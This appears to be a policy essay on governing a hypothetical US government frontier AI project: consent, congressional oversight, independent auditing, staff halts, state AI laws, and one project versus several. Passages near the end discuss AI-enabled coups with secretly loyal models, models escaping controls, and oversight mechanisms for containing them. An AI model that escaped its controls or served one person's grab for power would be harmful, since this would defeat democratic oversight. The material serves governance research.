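A government that asks voters or Congress for permission to build frontier AI has to describe its plans, and others can then check whether it follows them. Most of the safety benefit of consent would probably come from this checking. Approval alone does little, since a popular project can still be badly run. Nobody has tested any of this on a state AI project, so the evidence comes from psychology, older programs and other dangerous industries.

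### What fair procedures and trust do

In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police, the courts and their own lawbreaking, and a year later he surveyed 804 of them again. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people who considered the authorities legitimate broke the law less, even after he allowed for fear of punishment. Respondents' views of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether the outcome had favored them. To them, fair treatment mostly meant a chance to give their side to an official who was neutral, polite and honest.

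In surveys, people who think the police treat them fairly are more likely to say they obey the law. If fair treatment has a similar effect in AI, companies and citizens who lose an argument about a state project might still cooperate with it, provided they thought the argument was fair. But the surveys cannot easily rule out that law-abiding people just think better of the police. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that it had not yet shown that fair treatment causes compliance.

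People can also feel fairly treated by a procedure that gives them no influence. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could comment on a decision only after it was final rated it fairer than students who could not comment at all. Public hearings could likewise raise approval of an AI project without changing the project.

Trust has a similar weakness. In 2000 Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked students about 25 hazards. When students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities responsible for it saw smaller risks and larger benefits. For familiar hazards, trust made no significant difference. People would know very little about a secret AI project, so whether they accepted it would depend mainly on trust and hardly at all on how dangerous it was.

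### Legislators who can ask questions in public

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that members of Congress rarely monitor agencies for problems. They usually investigate after a "fire alarm", meaning a complaint from constituents, companies or campaigners. Almost nobody can raise an alarm about a secret project. Amy Zegart and Julie Quinn argued in 2010 that members of the intelligence committees have little reason to put time into that work because few voters or interest groups reward them for it.

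After a public vote to create an AI project, the neighbors of a data center, rival companies and civil liberties groups would know what to watch. Their complaints would give legislators a reason to hold hearings and attach conditions to the next budget. Congress stopped Total Information Awareness, which it could debate openly, but twice extended the law used to justify the NSA's secret telephone program.

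Current federal AI policy lacks this kind of alarm. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), the White House had still not published its framework for testing frontier models in September. Senators can hardly question officials in an open hearing about rules that outsiders cannot read.

Public support makes legislators more willing to fund a project than to question it. The joint committee that supervised the Atomic Energy Commission became one of its main promoters, and contracts in their districts gave many members of Congress a reason not to scrutinize Apollo closely. One remedy is to let the minority party investigate. In Germany, a quarter of Bundestag members can force an inquiry, whereas in Congress the majority usually controls subpoenas.

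### Outsiders who find mistakes

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that would let investigators with legal authority decode calls. The NSA had designed its algorithm and kept it secret. The government invited five outside experts to study the algorithm, and they found nothing wrong with it. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a device that used the system and found a flaw outside the algorithm that let people keep the encryption while blocking investigators' access.

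Blaze could look wherever he liked, and his career did not depend on the NSA. A project that needs public consent has to publish more, which draws in outsiders like him who find mistakes that insiders missed or preferred not to mention. Officials also find it harder to put off fixing a mistake once it is public.

Publishing something does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the internet, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Cleared researchers who test a secret model would also need the freedom to choose their own tests. The experts who reviewed the Clipper encryption chip had a narrow assignment and missed problems outside it.

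### An agency that grades its own work

A state AI project could easily end up judging its own safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomized trial with the state regulator, published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The others were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings.

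Auditors hired by the factories reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to cut pollution. This suggests that the AI companies' plan to hire their own safety auditors has a flaw that money alone can't fix. A government project would have the same flaw if its testers reported to the official responsible for finishing the model on time.

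*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice on weapons plants the Department of Energy can reject, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules bind commercial reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI project's board to have binding powers and thinks Congress would have to grant them by law. A public vote in Congress could therefore improve safety directly, because an agency that sets up its own board can take away the board's powers whenever it finds them inconvenient.

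The usual argument for self-review is that insiders know the system best. NASA's mostly internal inquiry into the Apollo 1 fire did criticize the capsule severely, though it was weaker on management. Independent testers for AI are also scarce. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. Most also put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, supported the survey. A law requiring independent tests would achieve little until somebody hires and trains people to run them.

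### Staff who object

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

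The engineers could speak, but they could not stop the launch or reach the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff on an AI project to be able to do both. She would let any technical employee briefly halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. For disputes that take longer to settle, she recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, decides. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

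Public consent would help employees report problems, because they could compare what they saw with a published charter and the law that created the project could protect them. Current protection is patchy. It covers contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but few people could prove that an unfinished model poses a specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

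Spies or saboteurs could abuse the power to halt training, so longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Resignations are another risk, because if researchers consider a project illegitimate, the most cautious ones may leave first, leaving fewer people likely to object. The protests over Project Maven and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show that some AI researchers leave on principle.

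### Cooperation that nobody can force

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration started the program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to a regulator that could take away their licenses, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA has since received more than a million reports, many about near misses that no inspector could have seen.

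A state AI project would need candor from companies, which may be the only ones to know that a model nearly escaped its controls. The Pentagon's technology chief is building the current incident reporting system, and a company that has fallen out with the Pentagon might well report only what it has to. Trust would also depend on knowing the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, and that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published.

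A government can buy cooperation or compel it under the Defense Production Act. Both methods work for obtaining chips and computing time, which officials can count, but they work much less well for getting people to be honest about mistakes.

Allies are even freer to withhold cooperation, and a vote in Congress gives them no say. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, addresses this in *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a plain-English draft treaty for a shared project.

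### When trust makes people stop looking

High public trust can make a project less safe. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster called it "man-made" and found that regulators had sided with the industry they supervised. For years, both had assured the public that the plants were safe. New precautions would have suggested that the existing ones were inadequate, so both had a reason to avoid improvements in order to keep the public's trust.

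In 1986, NASA was an open, well-liked civilian agency, but its managers had become too confident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA's openness did not prevent the disaster, though it did make the inquiry public.

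If a popular AI project went several years without an accident, legislators might skip hearings and managers might treat safety tests as a formality. A rising approval rating would then be a poor sign of safety. It would be more useful to ask people what would make them withdraw their approval, and to make sure the project publishes that information.

### Which safety laws would reach a federal project

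The best-known American laws on frontier AI safety come from the states, and they would barely apply to a federally run laboratory. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has similar rules and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

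| Who trains the model | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | Almost certainly does not apply | Does not apply |
| A contractor working for a federal agency | Applies in part, unless the contract conflicts with it | Probably applies in part |
| A company selling its own commercial model to the government | Applies, with exceptions for federal uses | Applies, with exceptions for federal uses |

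New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the state's law, covers only a "person" that trains a frontier model, and defines "person" as only individuals and nongovernmental bodies. New York also exempted Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps fund. California's law does not define "person", but its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a federal agency's budget may not count as revenue.

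Both laws also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. California Assembly records list this exception among the amendments to the bill. The exception could free contractors from much of the law too, because their published plans would not have to address dangers from lawful federal work.

The Constitution would block most state control even without these exceptions. States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors, but a neutral law can stand even if it raises federal costs. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford to claim compensation for illness, because the law singled out the federal government.

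California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat all large developers alike, so a contractor could probably not escape them just by working for the government. But California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so an agency could write a contract that forbids the contractor to report incidents to the state. New York's law has no such clause, although a court would probably stop the state from using it to shut down a federal program. Both laws let developers remove national security information from what they publish, but the developer must explain the removal as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

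The two laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a project that found a more efficient training method could fall outside them no matter how capable its model was.

Federal law provides some general checks. Inspectors general can investigate dangers to public health and safety within their departments, and the Government Accountability Office can audit spending. Neither specializes in AI. The defense secretary can block some of his inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but must notify Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's.

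Congress may soon override the state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years. A federal law written only for companies would leave the government's own models with almost no specific safety rules.

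### One project or several

Supporters of a single national project think it would be easier to guard and less rushed than several competing laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to create one, notes that a single project could apply one set of danger thresholds without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Companies' safety policies sometimes allow them to relax their rules because of that risk.

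Having more projects also raises the chance that one of them makes a fatal mistake. If each had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and the chances were independent, five projects would have about a 23% chance of at least one disaster. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because laboratories use similar methods and would tend to miss the same problems.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions most of these advantages. Merging the laboratories' computers might lengthen the United States' lead over China and give it more time to be careful. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, and a president who had justified the project as a race would find it hard to pause. One site would be easier to guard than five, but spies would try harder to get in, and a very large project might have more employees and buildings to protect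 than several small ones. Regulation might restrain competing companies nearly as well as a merger.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rivals with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", but thinks the number of projects matters less than how well either approach is carried out.

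*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Someone attempting this normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that need, especially if its builders had secretly made it loyal to one person or if only a few leaders could use the best models. Replacing an AI project's staff with AI would likewise weaken staff refusal as a safeguard, because fewer people would be in a position to object or resign on principle.

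American consent to the project would do little to reassure Beijing, and foreign governments might not wait to see how it turned out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against an AI Manhattan Project. They expect rival states to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, beginning with spying and cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centers. They argue that this threat could deter everyone, much as nuclear weapons do. Their warning about provocation is reasonable, although the nuclear comparison is shaky because a missile launch is far easier to recognize than a rival's progress in software.

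Neither side has a decisive case. The security argument for the project is strongest if companies cannot protect their models even with government help. But Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several laboratories. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a government that has taken over every laboratory cannot easily restore competition. Supporters would therefore need to show which limits would still hold once the project became powerful.

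### A design for a hypothetical project

If Congress decided to build frontier AI in a civilian laboratory owned by the Department of Energy and run by a contractor, it could write the following rules into the founding law. The halts and the safety board come mainly from Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals.

| Question | Rule | Cost in secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes it? | Congress, in a public law that states the purpose and sets a spending limit | Months of debate, and rivals learn that the project exists |
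| Who hears about problems? | A joint committee of 20 legislators, half from each party, each with one cleared aide | 40 more people who could leak |
| Who can stop it? | Any technical employee for an hour, and the president or the safety board for longer | False alarms and lost computing time |
| What does it publish? | Its budget, rules and legal opinions, with summaries of tests and accidents | Rivals learn its pace and some of its weaknesses |
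| Who tests it? | A separate federal office, and outside teams that the office picks at random | Delays for security clearances, and more people with access to the model |
| When does its authority expire? | After two years, unless Congress votes to renew it | Harder hiring and planning, and rivals know the date |

The safety board would have five Senate-confirmed civilian members with technical expertise, no more than three of them from one party. The project would need four votes to begin training a large model, to continue after the first stage of training, to use the model internally or to give it wider access to other systems. One party's members therefore could not approve any of these steps alone. At each point the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough.

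If each of the four reviews took two weeks, they would delay a model by eight weeks, almost a third of a six-month lead over a rival. The delay could be much longer. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses because researchers do not yet know how to make a complete safety case for models far more capable than today's. A government that would not accept such a pause should not promise the public that the board can stop the project.

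Only the board could restart training after a long halt. The president could stop training but not overrule the board, and many presidents would resist that restriction during a crisis. As a compromise, the law could leave military and diplomatic decisions to the president and confine the board to technical safety. The board would still have to approve any model before the armed forces used it.

The committee would learn of every failed safety test, attempted theft and halt within 72 hours. Any five members could call witnesses, so a majority sympathetic to the project could not prevent questions. For emergencies, the government could adapt CRITIC, its existing system for urgent intelligence warnings. Such warnings used to take nine and a half hours to reach the White House, but within a year of CRITIC's introduction they were arriving in under an hour, according to a declassified CIA account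 that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

The project would keep secret its weights, training methods, security arrangements and any test details that could help an attacker. It would have to publish its legal opinions at least 60 days before each renewal vote, so that Congress could not unknowingly extend a secret interpretation, as it did with the telephone program. If Congress let the authority lapse, training would stop, but guards and security staff would stay to protect the existing models.

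Fixed terms might not keep the board independent. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to act. The founding law could bar the project from spending money on training whenever the safety board had fewer than four members. That would discourage a president from emptying the board, but it would also let senators who opposed the project stop it by refusing to confirm nominees.

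Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Written rules alone would not be enough, but the law could also let several private companies keep building models nearly as capable. People outside the government would then have the skill to notice misconduct and the tools to resist it. This would give up part of the security advantage of a single project, because thieves would have more than one target.
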